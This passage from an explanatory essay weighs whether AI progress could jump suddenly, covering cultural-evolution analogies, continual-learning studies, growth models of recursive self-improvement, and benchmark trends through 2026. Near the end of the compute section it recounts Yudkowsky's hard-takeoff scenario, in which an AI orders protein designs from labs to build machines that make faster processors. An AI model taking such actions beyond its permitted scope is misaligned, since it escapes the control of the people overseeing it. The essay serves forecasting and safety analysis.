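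Kulveit suggests instead that culture was a new evolutionary process. Ideas spread from brain to brain, change along the way and survive if they spread well. Once each idea was copied more than once on average, a search for useful ideas began that ran much faster than genetic evolution and led to fire, language and trade. To show how such a search might start abruptly, he imagines a world in which anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits can cast a spell that makes them 50% fitter. Apes there could easily pass on 128 bits, and the jump would come when one of them found the right string. Similarly, a telephone line carries far more data once there is a modem at each end, although the wire is the same. Learning to use symbols may have increased how much apes could pass on in the same way.

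The two accounts have different implications for AI. If human ancestors lacked the capacity to pass on knowledge, then AI developers, who can copy a whole model exactly, have nothing comparable left to gain. If they lacked one small discovery that made their existing capacity much more useful, AI could be missing such a discovery too. Pope says he wasn't trying to explain why the jump happened to humans in particular. An unused reserve had to exist, but other conditions may also have been necessary. Kulveit objects that if any kind of reserve counts, the claim becomes easy to accept and supports few conclusions about AI.

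He also warns against inferring the cause of the jump from what humans are like now. Children learn from other people much better than young chimpanzees do, but thousands of generations of life with culture may have produced that skill. Similarly, chihuahuas are very unlike wolves, but that doesn't show that their wild ancestors had an unused capacity for loyalty. The warning applies to his own account as much as to Pope's. The archaeological record doesn't favor either account, because the very slow start it shows fits poorly with both a spell and a hundred-thousandfold lead.

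### Whether explaining one jump rules out others

Pope concludes that if people understand why human abilities jumped, and the cause doesn't apply to AI, they should stop using evolution as evidence about AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this goes too far. He argues that if humans had reached their present abilities through millions of years of steady progress, people would reasonably expect AI progress to be smoother. So the actual, sudden history must raise the probability of sudden AI progress at least a little.

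Mowshowitz is right about the logic, but the evidence may raise the probability of a sharp threshold in intelligence only slightly. Christiano's limit of 1/*q* applies here too, where *q* is the chance of a jump like ours without such a threshold. If Pope is right that almost any species would jump once its learning began to add up, *q* could be 0.9. The evidence could then raise a 10% probability of a sharp threshold to at most 11%. If Kulveit is right that nobody understands what happened, *q* is much less certain.

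Mowshowitz also thinks that Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff look a lot like the human one. AI systems that help build AI resemble people who work out how to teach others, and AI systems that collect training data resemble people who write textbooks. Even if automation came in stages over a few years, it would be sudden compared with the centuries of industry. Pope's argument allows for this, because it concerns whether AI has a reserve as large as the one he thinks culture released. A smaller reserve could still transform the world within years.

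Farming and industry also sped up growth, but long after people had begun to pass on knowledge, so the start of that practice can't be the direct cause of either acceleration. One commenter on Pope's essay points to the scientific revolution and suggests that AI has its own overhang in the enormous stock of knowledge people have recorded. Models have been trained on much of it but may not yet be able to use it well.

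The commenter explains the idea with two schoolchildren who score 95% and 100% on the same test. The second is slightly more curious, reads more and better books each year, and is far ahead by the end of university. He also imagines giving digital copies of himself 1,000 years to study the whole internet. Copies of him at 12 would probably produce little of value, but copies of him at 19 would have some chance of producing a great deal, because by then he was better at deciding what to learn next. An AI that crossed a similar point could suddenly get much more out of text it had already read.

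Another participant replied that developers can use each model to choose or write the training data for the next. If they do, much of the gain should come gradually, over successive models. A jump would then be smaller but still possible, because a model's choices help only once it can judge texts well. Nobody knows how much of the value in recorded knowledge today's models have already extracted.

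### How far past the threshold humans are

Yudkowsky considered the idea of a one-time gain ten years before Pope, in a series of points and counterpoints. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better. The more these advantages contributed to the Moon landing, the less better brains can have contributed. Better brains might therefore be worth less than the Moon landing suggests.

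The obvious reply is that communication and intelligence work together. Chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years, even if engineers wired their brains so that skills passed directly from one to another. But no one person discovered electricity and put it to use alone. Speech and writing let people build on each other's thinking over centuries. If no further inventions of that kind are possible, most of the human gain can't happen again.

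Another counterpoint is that people may be only just past the threshold, perhaps 1% of the way to perfect communication rather than 99%. They can talk, but they can't transfer a complete skill from one head to another or make a thousand copies of Einstein that share their thoughts. AI systems might be able to do both.

That still might not leave much to gain, because the first 1% could have been worth more than all the rest. In Yudkowsky's example, a civilisation has a constant population of 100 million, and its success depends on the largest body of thinking its members can combine. Multiplying the number of people by the share of their work they can combine gives the same results as his example, with a minimum of one person's work, since anyone can think alone.

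| Population | Share of work they can combine | Largest combined effort, in one person's work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 million |
| 100 million | 99% | 99 million |

A thousand people who combine 1% of their work achieve more than 100 million who can't combine any. But a thousand who communicate perfectly still achieve far less than 100 million who combine 1%, so a small group of AI systems wouldn't overtake humanity through better communication alone.

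For a population of 100 million, going from no communication to 1% of perfect communication multiplies the result by a million, and going from 1% to 99% multiplies it by another 99. The second gain is much smaller than the first but still very large, so the remaining gains aren't necessarily small just because the biggest one is in the past. If humans are already at 99%, however, perfect communication could add only about 1%.

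Yudkowsky gives two reasons to doubt that the first 1% matters most. The first is that a chain reaction doesn't behave this way. Impurities in a reactor absorb neutrons, and a small remaining loss can determine whether k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, exceeds 1. The second is that if speech and writing had already brought most of the benefit of communication, it is hard to explain why the printing press and the industrial growth that followed brought so much more. The example is suggestive, but much else changed in the three centuries between Gutenberg and the steam engine, including the size of the population.

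He concludes that humans probably did cross thresholds of this kind, but that it would be strange if none were left. Every improvement is in a sense a one-time gain, because nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new inventions keep coming. He admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains. Pope could accept most of this, since he needs only the narrower claim that AI development has no loss comparable to the one that culture ended. The way companies release their models makes that claim harder to defend.

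### What released models forget

Developers normally freeze a model's weights when they release it. *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an October 2026 opinion column in Mint, explains that nothing the model processes afterwards becomes part of it. Kulveit uses this fact to argue against Pope. He suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then checking in another conversation whether the model has retained it.

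Many AI products now have a feature called memory, but it works differently from a person's. *AI amnesia* (Kumari, 2026) describes how an application stores notes about a user and puts the relevant ones into the model's context, the text available to the model while it answers. The model behaves as if it remembered, although its weights have not changed. As the context fills up, the model may also overlook details that are still there.

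When a conversation ends, whatever the model worked out is lost unless it was saved to a file or passed on to a person, somewhat as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. This looks like the loss that Pope says AI doesn't have, but it affects a smaller share of what is learned. Animals did nearly all their learning during their lives, while a language model does most of its learning in training, and developers keep the result. If models could also keep what they learn in use, they would be adding to a large stock of knowledge, whereas human culture had to build its stock from almost nothing.

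*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* argues that the missing part could matter more than its size suggests. It names three ingredients of progress: producing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those without limit. Pope concentrates on how well people and models transmit ideas, and says little about the other two ingredients. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without any new data, because they can judge which ideas make sense and then build on them.

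AI systems can do something similar where software can check the answer, as in chess or formal proofs, but no such checker exists for running a business or planning a military campaign. When the review appeared, publicly available models could often tell a good idea from a bad one, but they lost the benefit when the context ended unless developers trained them further. The review's author expects future AI to have all three ingredients in every field. He thinks this change will probably take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

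### Attempts at lasting learning

An AI system can learn from use through changes to the model's weights or to its harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and notes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of learning over long series of tasks, distinguishes between the two.

Work on updating a model's weights has had some striking results on small problems. According to Mint, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in June 2025 how a language model could write its own training notes and use them to update its weights. A small model that had solved none of the puzzles in a test set then solved over 70% of them. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) trains a model to write each text it receives into its weights so that it doesn't have to look the text up again. The training rewards the model for acquiring new knowledge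 and takes account of what it forgets.

Forgetting is an old problem in this research, because an update that stores one thing can damage another. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), Qwen3 models learned just twenty facts, one after another. The models could recite a new fact more easily than they could use it, and varied examples helped them more than repetition. When a model stopped using an earlier fact correctly, the probabilities it gave to possible answers sometimes still held a trace of the fact.

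Larger updates can be less harmful. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), researchers continued training six models on text from after their original data ended. Five of the six also got better at questions about earlier events. This is good evidence that a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones, but people chose the data and ran the training. A model that learned from its own work would also have to judge what was worth keeping.

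Learning through the harness is already in use, and two studies in 2026 measured how much it helps. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on series of related problems in six fields. In one series, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels. It scores higher if it needs fewer searches, so a system that remembers what the labels mean should improve. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables, so the system also has to discard what is no longer true.

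The study defines a system's gain as its improvement over the score it gets when it starts each problem afresh, divided by the largest improvement possible. For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The best gain in the study, 25.4%, came from simply leaving the whole history in the context of Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's models. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad, and the most expensive memory system gained 8.6%. Systems often kept their early conclusions despite feedback that those conclusions were wrong.

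In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience helps AI agents do machine-learning research, a question that bears more directly on takeoff. Five agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked through series of related problems, such as forecasting traffic or finding the equation behind some data, usually with 30 minutes for each problem. One version of each agent kept its conversation, files and results from earlier problems, and the other started afresh every time.

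| Share of the time used | Average lead of the experienced version, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 25% | 24.0 |
| 100% | 1.2 |

At the deadline, only two of the five experienced agents were still ahead. They had found good solutions sooner, but the others had nearly caught up. Qin and colleagues also gave agents written lessons from earlier problems, which changed how the agents started but did not reliably improve their final results. Most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, and no series had more than five problems.

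So far, experience gives these agents a head start, much like the one Pope attributes to saturated animal channels. But the test could easily miss a bigger effect, because if an agent can solve a problem in 30 minutes without experience, experience can do little except save time. Nichols and colleagues raised the same problem with experiments on human groups.

Lasting learning would come closer to repeating the human gain if each lesson made later ones easier and this continued over thousands of problems. Current research doesn't suggest that one invention would bring this about, and the abilities involved may well arrive one at a time. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) finds that different kinds of change call for different methods. Training by reward during use works best when facts have changed, but it easily goes wrong if the rewards are unreliable. Compressing the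 context saves computing but does little to help a model learn new tasks.

Developers also have a reason to keep the weights fixed that has no counterpart in natural selection. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is the loss of its certification. Safety reviews and tests apply to one exact set of weights, so any change puts their results in doubt. The columnist in Mint guesses that safety concerns are the main reason companies have not released models that keep learning, and expects them to do so before long. If companies gradually improve such methods in private for years and then release them all at once, the change could be abrupt for everyone else.

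## What digital minds could do that human culture cannot

Four limits slow human culture. People can't rebuild their own brains, so a physicist has much the same brain as an ice-age forager. Children need about twenty years of teaching before they can add anything to a science. Most of that teaching goes through language, which is slow. Christophe Coupé and colleagues reported in 2019 that speakers of 17 languages conveyed an average of about 39 bits of information per second. When experts die, whatever they haven't taught or written down is lost.

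A mind that runs as software could escape all four limits. Developers could copy it once it is trained, pool what the copies learn, run it faster and change its design. A system can have one of these advantages without the others, and their costs differ greatly.

### Copying a trained mind

A digital mind could pass on its skills by being copied instead of teaching them, and a saved copy would also make its death matter less. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?*, a forum essay about how far AI might surpass people, points out that it is hard to train a student to the level of an unusually accomplished person, and that copying that person would be much easier.

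Today's AI systems have this advantage in full. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which a fast connection can transfer in a quarter of an hour. Running the copies is the main expense. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, and writing a token takes two. The computing used to train a model on 20 trillion tokens could therefore write 60 trillion. If training took 90 days, the same chips could run about 110,000 copies for the next 90 days, with each copy writing 70 tokens per second. That is about twenty times as fast as people talk. The real number of copies would be lower, since chips are less efficient at writing than at training.

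In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) expect the number of researchers to jump once an AI can do all the work of AI research, because its developer could soon run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

### Sharing what one copy learned

Speech lets people share what they learn, but slowly and with many misunderstandings, while neural networks can share it much more directly. In a large training run, many copies of a network process different examples at the same time. Each copy computes adjustments to its weights, and a computer averages these and applies the result to all the copies, so each one also learns from the examples the others processed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2023 that this makes digital minds far better than people at sharing knowledge. At speech's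 rate of 39 bits per second, reading a terabyte of weights aloud would take about 6,500 years. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since much of the information in the weights may be redundant.

Sharing this way requires the chips to exchange huge numbers of adjustments, often after every step, so developers pack the chips into data centres with very fast connections. It also works only while all the copies have the same weights.

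Released systems mostly lack this advantage because their weights stay frozen. Merging two models that have learned different things is harder still. Averaging their weights sometimes works if both started as the same model, but the weights of unrelated models don't correspond.

### Running faster

A neuron can send at most a few hundred signals per second, while a computer chip goes through billions of cycles. Current language models write faster than people, although they often need many more words to solve a problem.

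Running a model faster takes more computing capacity per copy. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for each fragment of text the model writes, but a single fetch can serve many copies. Running only a few copies as fast as possible leaves much of the chips' computing capacity unused, so a developer with a fixed number of chips has to choose between faster copies and more copies.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research organisation Forethought illustrate how far the number and speed of AIs could grow in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). In one scenario, a company starts with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Improved software eventually lets it run 30 million AIs that are more capable and think at 120 times human speed, so the number of copies grows much more (a thousandfold) than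 their speed (fourfold). Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

### Redesigning the mind itself

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark classifies life by what it can redesign. Bacteria are Life 1.0, because evolution determines both their hardware (their bodies) and their software (their behaviour). Humans are Life 2.0, because they can redesign much of their software by learning languages and professions. Tegmark estimates that a person's synapses store about 100 terabytes and human DNA only about one gigabyte, so people can learn far more than they could inherit through genes. Human hardware is still mostly the work of evolution, although he suggests that people with pacemakers or artificial knees might count as Life 2.1. Life 3.0 could redesign both its software and its hardware.

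The layout of a person's neurons is hardware, but the layout of an artificial network is software that runs on ordinary chips. An AI could therefore redesign the counterpart of its brain, which no human can do, long before it could build its own chips. At that stage it would not yet be Life 3.0 in Tegmark's terms.

Present systems have this advantage only in part. They write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, but people still direct the work. Redesign also takes the most resources of any of these advantages, because researchers have to test new ideas and most of them fail. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and nearly all of the rest went into experiments.

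### Two ways to bypass culture

The claim that AI could bypass human culture may mean that AI could inherit the results of culture without schooling, or that it would no longer need a population of contributors to produce new results. Present systems already do much of the first. Training is a kind of schooling, and a leading model is trained on far more text than any student reads, but developers pay for it once per model instead of once per person.

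Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the training data available to AI leaves out a lot, including knowledge that people can't easily put into words. But an AI might make better use of what people have written than people do. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* gives the example of ReLU, a simple rule for when an artificial neuron becomes active. A 2000 paper in *Nature* described its benefits, but AI researchers ignored the paper for about a decade, and ReLU became dominant only around 2015.

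Doing without a population is much harder under Henrich's formula, in which skill changes by −α + β(ε + ln *N*), where α is the loss from copying and *N* is the population size. Software can copy a skill exactly, which makes α zero. Skill then improves in a group of any size, so there is no critical population.

But exact copies also tend to have the same ideas, which makes β, the variation between them, small. Raising *N* from 1,000 copies to a million increases ε + ln *N* from 7.5 to 14.4, so progress slightly less than doubles. If the copies were also half as varied, the whole gain would disappear. A company could create variation by giving its copies different data, instructions or problems, but it would still be relying on a population of contributors, in its data centre.

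### When redesign feeds on itself

If each improvement an AI makes to its own design leads on average to *k* more, the improvements add up like the neutrons in Fermi's reactor. The total, including the first improvement, is 2 if *k* is 0.5, 10 if *k* is 0.9, and unlimited if *k* is 1 or more. Feedback by itself is not unusual. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better computer chips, which run better tools for designing chips.

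In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar number for AI research as a whole. He divides the gain that an improvement brings to later research by the rate at which progress gets harder. Suppose an improvement could make later research 10% more productive, but only 60% of that gain survives testing and reaches the next system. If the improvement also makes further progress 5% harder, the number is 0.10 × 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = 1.2. Because this is above 1, the gains grow from one round to the next. In Burtsev's basic model, adding researchers or chips speeds up progress without changing this number, so AI can improve quickly while the number is below 1, or slowly while it is above 1.

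The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. With a *k* of 1.1, improvements per round double about every seven rounds. A doubling takes three and a half years if each round requires six months of design and training, but seven weeks if each round takes a week.

### A growth model for AI research

Economists usually describe research by its inputs and outputs. A standard model, which Ord traces to the economist Charles Jones, can be written as

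d*A*/d*t* = *A*^φ × *L*^λ

Here *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the amount of research labour. In many models of AI, *A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work an AI can do with a given amount of computing. The exponent φ shows how past progress affects new discoveries. If φ is less than 1, doubling *A* less than doubles the pace of improvement, so a fixed number of researchers achieve a smaller percentage gain each year. The exponent λ shows how much extra labour helps, and is usually less than 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work.

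If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, research labour *L* is proportional to the AI's efficiency *A*, and the right-hand side becomes proportional to *A*^(φ + λ). Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(1 − φ − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| φ + λ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
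| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With φ + λ at 1.2, *A* would reach infinity after 7.7 years. The speed also depends on the starting point. If a huge automated workforce achieved the first doubling in a month, ten doublings would take less than six months.

Ord doubts that growth could follow this curve for long. The equation treats feedback as instantaneous, but someone has to design, train and test each new system. He proves that *A* can reach infinity in a finite time only if the length of each round shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large the improvements are. He considers this very unlikely. In the path he finds plausible, automation speeds up growth until the rounds can't get any shorter. Growth then continues at a fast but constant exponential rate and eventually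 levels off. This could still be a hard takeoff. If each round took a month and doubled efficiency, software would become about 4,000 times as efficient in a year.

### What the estimates say

To find out whether φ + λ is greater than 1, researchers usually estimate *r* = λ/(1 − φ), which exceeds 1 exactly when φ + λ does. For example, if λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5, then φ + λ is 1.1 and *r* is 1.2. The value of *r* is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Researchers estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, but this doesn't give them φ and λ separately.

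In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) presents his own estimate alongside earlier ones, including those by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 2025).

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
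| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Four pooled estimates | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges span 1. The results are sensitive to the inputs. Tadepalli assumes that each year AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff grows to about 2.4 times its size. Eth and Davidson think efficiency doubles roughly every six months, which would raise his result from 1.07 to 1.6. Ho and Whitfill warn that the measures of both research effort and progress are very imperfect, and call for experiments.

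Tadepalli also objects that the standard model implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI has to both become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and learn more of the remaining ones. Rapid progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. His central estimate for the return on learning new tasks is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. He says this figure reflects the ranges he chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

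These estimates mostly concern AI that does the research by itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate progress while people still do much of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their calculation, each extra point would have to make research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Engineers' reports about their own productivity imply about 9%, which is probably an overestimate. They conclude that AI is probably below the threshold but may be moving towards it.

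In a paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a chance of about 20% that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. They assume that after full automation, efficiency could rise between a million and ten million billion times before reaching effective limits, which they equate with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. One reader worried that people would mistake such crude estimates for evidence because they are presented formally. The worry seems justified, since a small change in *r* can turn an explosion into a slowdown.

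### Hanson: many contributors and a lot of content

In the 2008 debate, Hanson argued that progress needs many contributors. He also thought that most of a mind's power comes from how much it knows rather than from a clever design, so he admired Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense facts and rules by hand since 1984. If he is right, no single redesign will make an AI vastly more capable.

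Language models support part of his argument. They need an enormous amount of content, which millions of people produced, but they learn it through a fairly simple method, without anyone entering it by hand. Developers can then copy the trained model. The need for content is therefore a weaker obstacle to a takeoff than it appeared in 2008, but the need for many contributors is a stronger one, because a model that has learned existing knowledge still has to discover new things.

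Progress could accelerate even if it needs many contributors. In Burtsev's model, a group of laboratories can pass the threshold together even if none of them passes it alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to an average of 0.6 more improvements there and 0.5 at the other. Each laboratory has a *k* of 0.6 by itself, but the two together have a *k* of 1.1. Such a takeoff would fit Hanson's picture, since it would depend on ideas spreading and would not require any one project to get far ahead. His objection is therefore a better argument against one AI overtaking the world by itself than against rapid progress overall.

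### Chollet: intelligence depends on its surroundings

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment and other people. He thought most human ability lies in civilisation, including its books, tools and institutions, so a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve only a little more. He added that no human has designed a mind more intelligent than their own, and that science has made roughly steady progress even though the number of scientists has risen exponentially.

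Surroundings clearly matter, though the evidence from isolated children is poor. *How Smart Are Humans?* mentions children who grew up with little human contact and didn't seem much better than animals at solving problems. In the comments, its author discusses Genie, a girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation and never fully learned a language, but she had also suffered severe abuse.

However, surroundings alone can't explain human ability. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a bonobo and a girl who had similar exposure to language, but only the girl's sentences kept getting longer. An AI would also start with much of what Chollet says makes people capable, since it could read civilisation's records and use its tools. Many AIs working together might amount to a new civilisation.

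Chollet's argument is more persuasive about which abilities would improve. An AI learns best where it can get quick and reliable feedback. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will speed up its own progress in programming, mathematics and other work with checkable answers, while improving more slowly elsewhere. This self-improvement could make software much more efficient without making AI equally good at running a business. In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as the ability to learn a wide range of skills efficiently. A million copies of an AI can do far more work than one, but by that definition no copy is more intelligent than the original.

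### Thorstad: ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more effort. He relies partly on a study of research productivity by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, who found that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of components on a chip in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

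The growth model already allows for this, because a φ below 1 means that ideas get harder to find. The outcome depends on how fast they do. Research effort on chips doubled only about four times in that period, while the number of components doubled about 21 times. This gives an *r* of about 5, well above the threshold. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips they were improving, progress could have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. For the American economy as a whole, however, the same study's figures imply an *r* of only about a third.

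Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. Ord points out that such comparisons depend on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a program whose rating rises steadily also multiplies its odds of beating a given opponent. Neither ratings nor odds are obviously the right measure.

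The objection is strongest as an argument that an explosion would end. Eth and Davidson describe a study of many kinds of algorithms, in which nearly half had almost no efficiency gain for large datasets over several decades, while about a quarter took less than a year on average to double in efficiency. AI software has been among the faster-improving kinds, but that may change. In Burtsev's model, improvements can speed up further improvement for a while and then stop doing so as a field nears its limits. A new approach to AI could raise those limits. Thorstad's argument therefore makes endless acceleration implausible, but the easier improvements could still take AI far beyond the human level before progress slows.

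### Limits from computing power and experiments

More researchers are little help if they all have to wait for the same computers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a simple case in which two processes are both necessary and the total computing cost is the sum of their costs. If each accounts for half of the total and AI nearly eliminates the cost of one, the total falls by only about half. Progress then slows unless AI can also improve the other process.

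Eth and Davidson reply that experiments and training runs don't need a fixed amount of computing. Better algorithms have reduced the amount in the past, so an AI that improves its software can run more experiments on the same chips and train its successors faster. But small experiments may not be a good guide to large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study which found that the efficiency of initial training has improved about 1.5-fold per year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest ones. Some discoveries may therefore be useful, or even detectable, only with a great deal of computing.

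The supply of chips can also grow, because companies can spend the money they earn from more capable AI on data centres. This feedback is slower than changing software because it depends on factories, power and permission to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects. *How Smart Are Humans?* presents such limits as an advantage, because if AI progress depends mainly on computing power and data, people can control it by controlling those resources. This would be much harder if an AI could become more intelligent just by thinking of better algorithms.

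Faster thinking doesn't always make physical experiments faster. An AI that thinks 120 times as fast as a person still has to wait for cells to grow or a factory to produce a new chip. In Yudkowsky's hard takeoff scenario, an AI partly avoids this delay. It works out how proteins fold, sends designs to commercial laboratories that can make them within about three days, and uses the products to build tiny machines that can make faster processors. The scenario assumes the AI could get most of the design right with very few tests. Nobody knows whether that is possible, but it matters more for what an AI could do in the physical world than for AI research, where most experiments run on computers.

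## What AI progress so far shows about thresholds and self-improvement

If AI can escape the limits on human culture, its progress so far should show some sign of it. In Yudkowsky's view, progress can look smooth until shortly before a jump, while Christiano expects AI to become useful early and improve steadily. By December 2026, the evidence included a steady overall trend, very steep rises in scores on some tests, and the first outside estimate of how much AI speeds up its own development.

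### A steady index and a steep test

The research organisation Epoch AI's Capabilities Index draws on 37 tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. That month OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

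The switch itself produced a small jump. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the best earlier model, about a year's progress at the older rate. Since then the trend has been steeper but regular. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and estimates it at 90%.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, look very different. The test puts an AI into unfamiliar games without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The AI has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The table compares the best scores on the test with the same models' scores on Epoch's index.

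| Model | Release in 2026 | Capabilities Index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 167 | 62.7% |

Much of the contrast comes from the scales. A percentage has to stay between 0 and 100, so it tends to rise slowly at first, fast in the middle and slowly again near the top, even if the underlying ability rises steadily. Odds avoid this distortion because they have no upper limit. A score of 0.5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 199, and 62.7% to odds of about 1.7 to 1. Over 12 index points, that is an average increase in the odds of about 1.62 times per point.

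At that constant rate, Opus 4.8 should have scored 1.9%, which is close to its actual score, and Opus 5 about 11%. Opus 5 scored 30%, which the same curve predicts for a model 2.6 points higher on the index, or about two months of progress at 14 points a year. Smooth progress on the index can therefore account for most of the rise in scores, though four models are too few to test the curve properly.

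ARC Prize's scoring rule makes the curve even steeper. It divides the human benchmark for the number of actions on a level by the number the AI takes, then squares the result, so an AI that needs ten times as many actions scores 1% for the level instead of 10%. If its efficiency then doubles three times, to 80% of the benchmark, its score rises from 1% to 64%.

The record is also incomplete and not fully consistent. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model in June, because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed the secret questions. Fable 5 has a slightly higher index score than Opus 5, so its result might have added an intermediate point to the curve or shown that the jump came in June. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a new default prompt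 that invites models to carry notes forward, which makes comparison with the March scores less exact.

Memory matters a great deal on this test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the software around the model, Astra can carry forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a second score of 99.9% for a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. That run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. Both runs used the same weights, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

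This is a fairly good example of the abrupt improvement that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest might come once AI has long-term memory. But the large effect was on a single test, made up of small games. On Artificial Analysis's broader index (2026), Astra scored 53, which was 6 points higher than its predecessor and level with Claude Fable 5.1. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's launch announcement, calls Astra "a meaningful step change". He may be right about learning new games, and the 6-point gain doesn't rule that out, because a large improvement in one ability hardly changes an average of many.

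### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers had a similar argument a few years earlier. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks, including adding three-digit numbers, on which language models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, when their scores rose sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. If such abilities are common, the next model might acquire a dangerous one without warning.

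Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness usually came from the scoring. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of getting one token right raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
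|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

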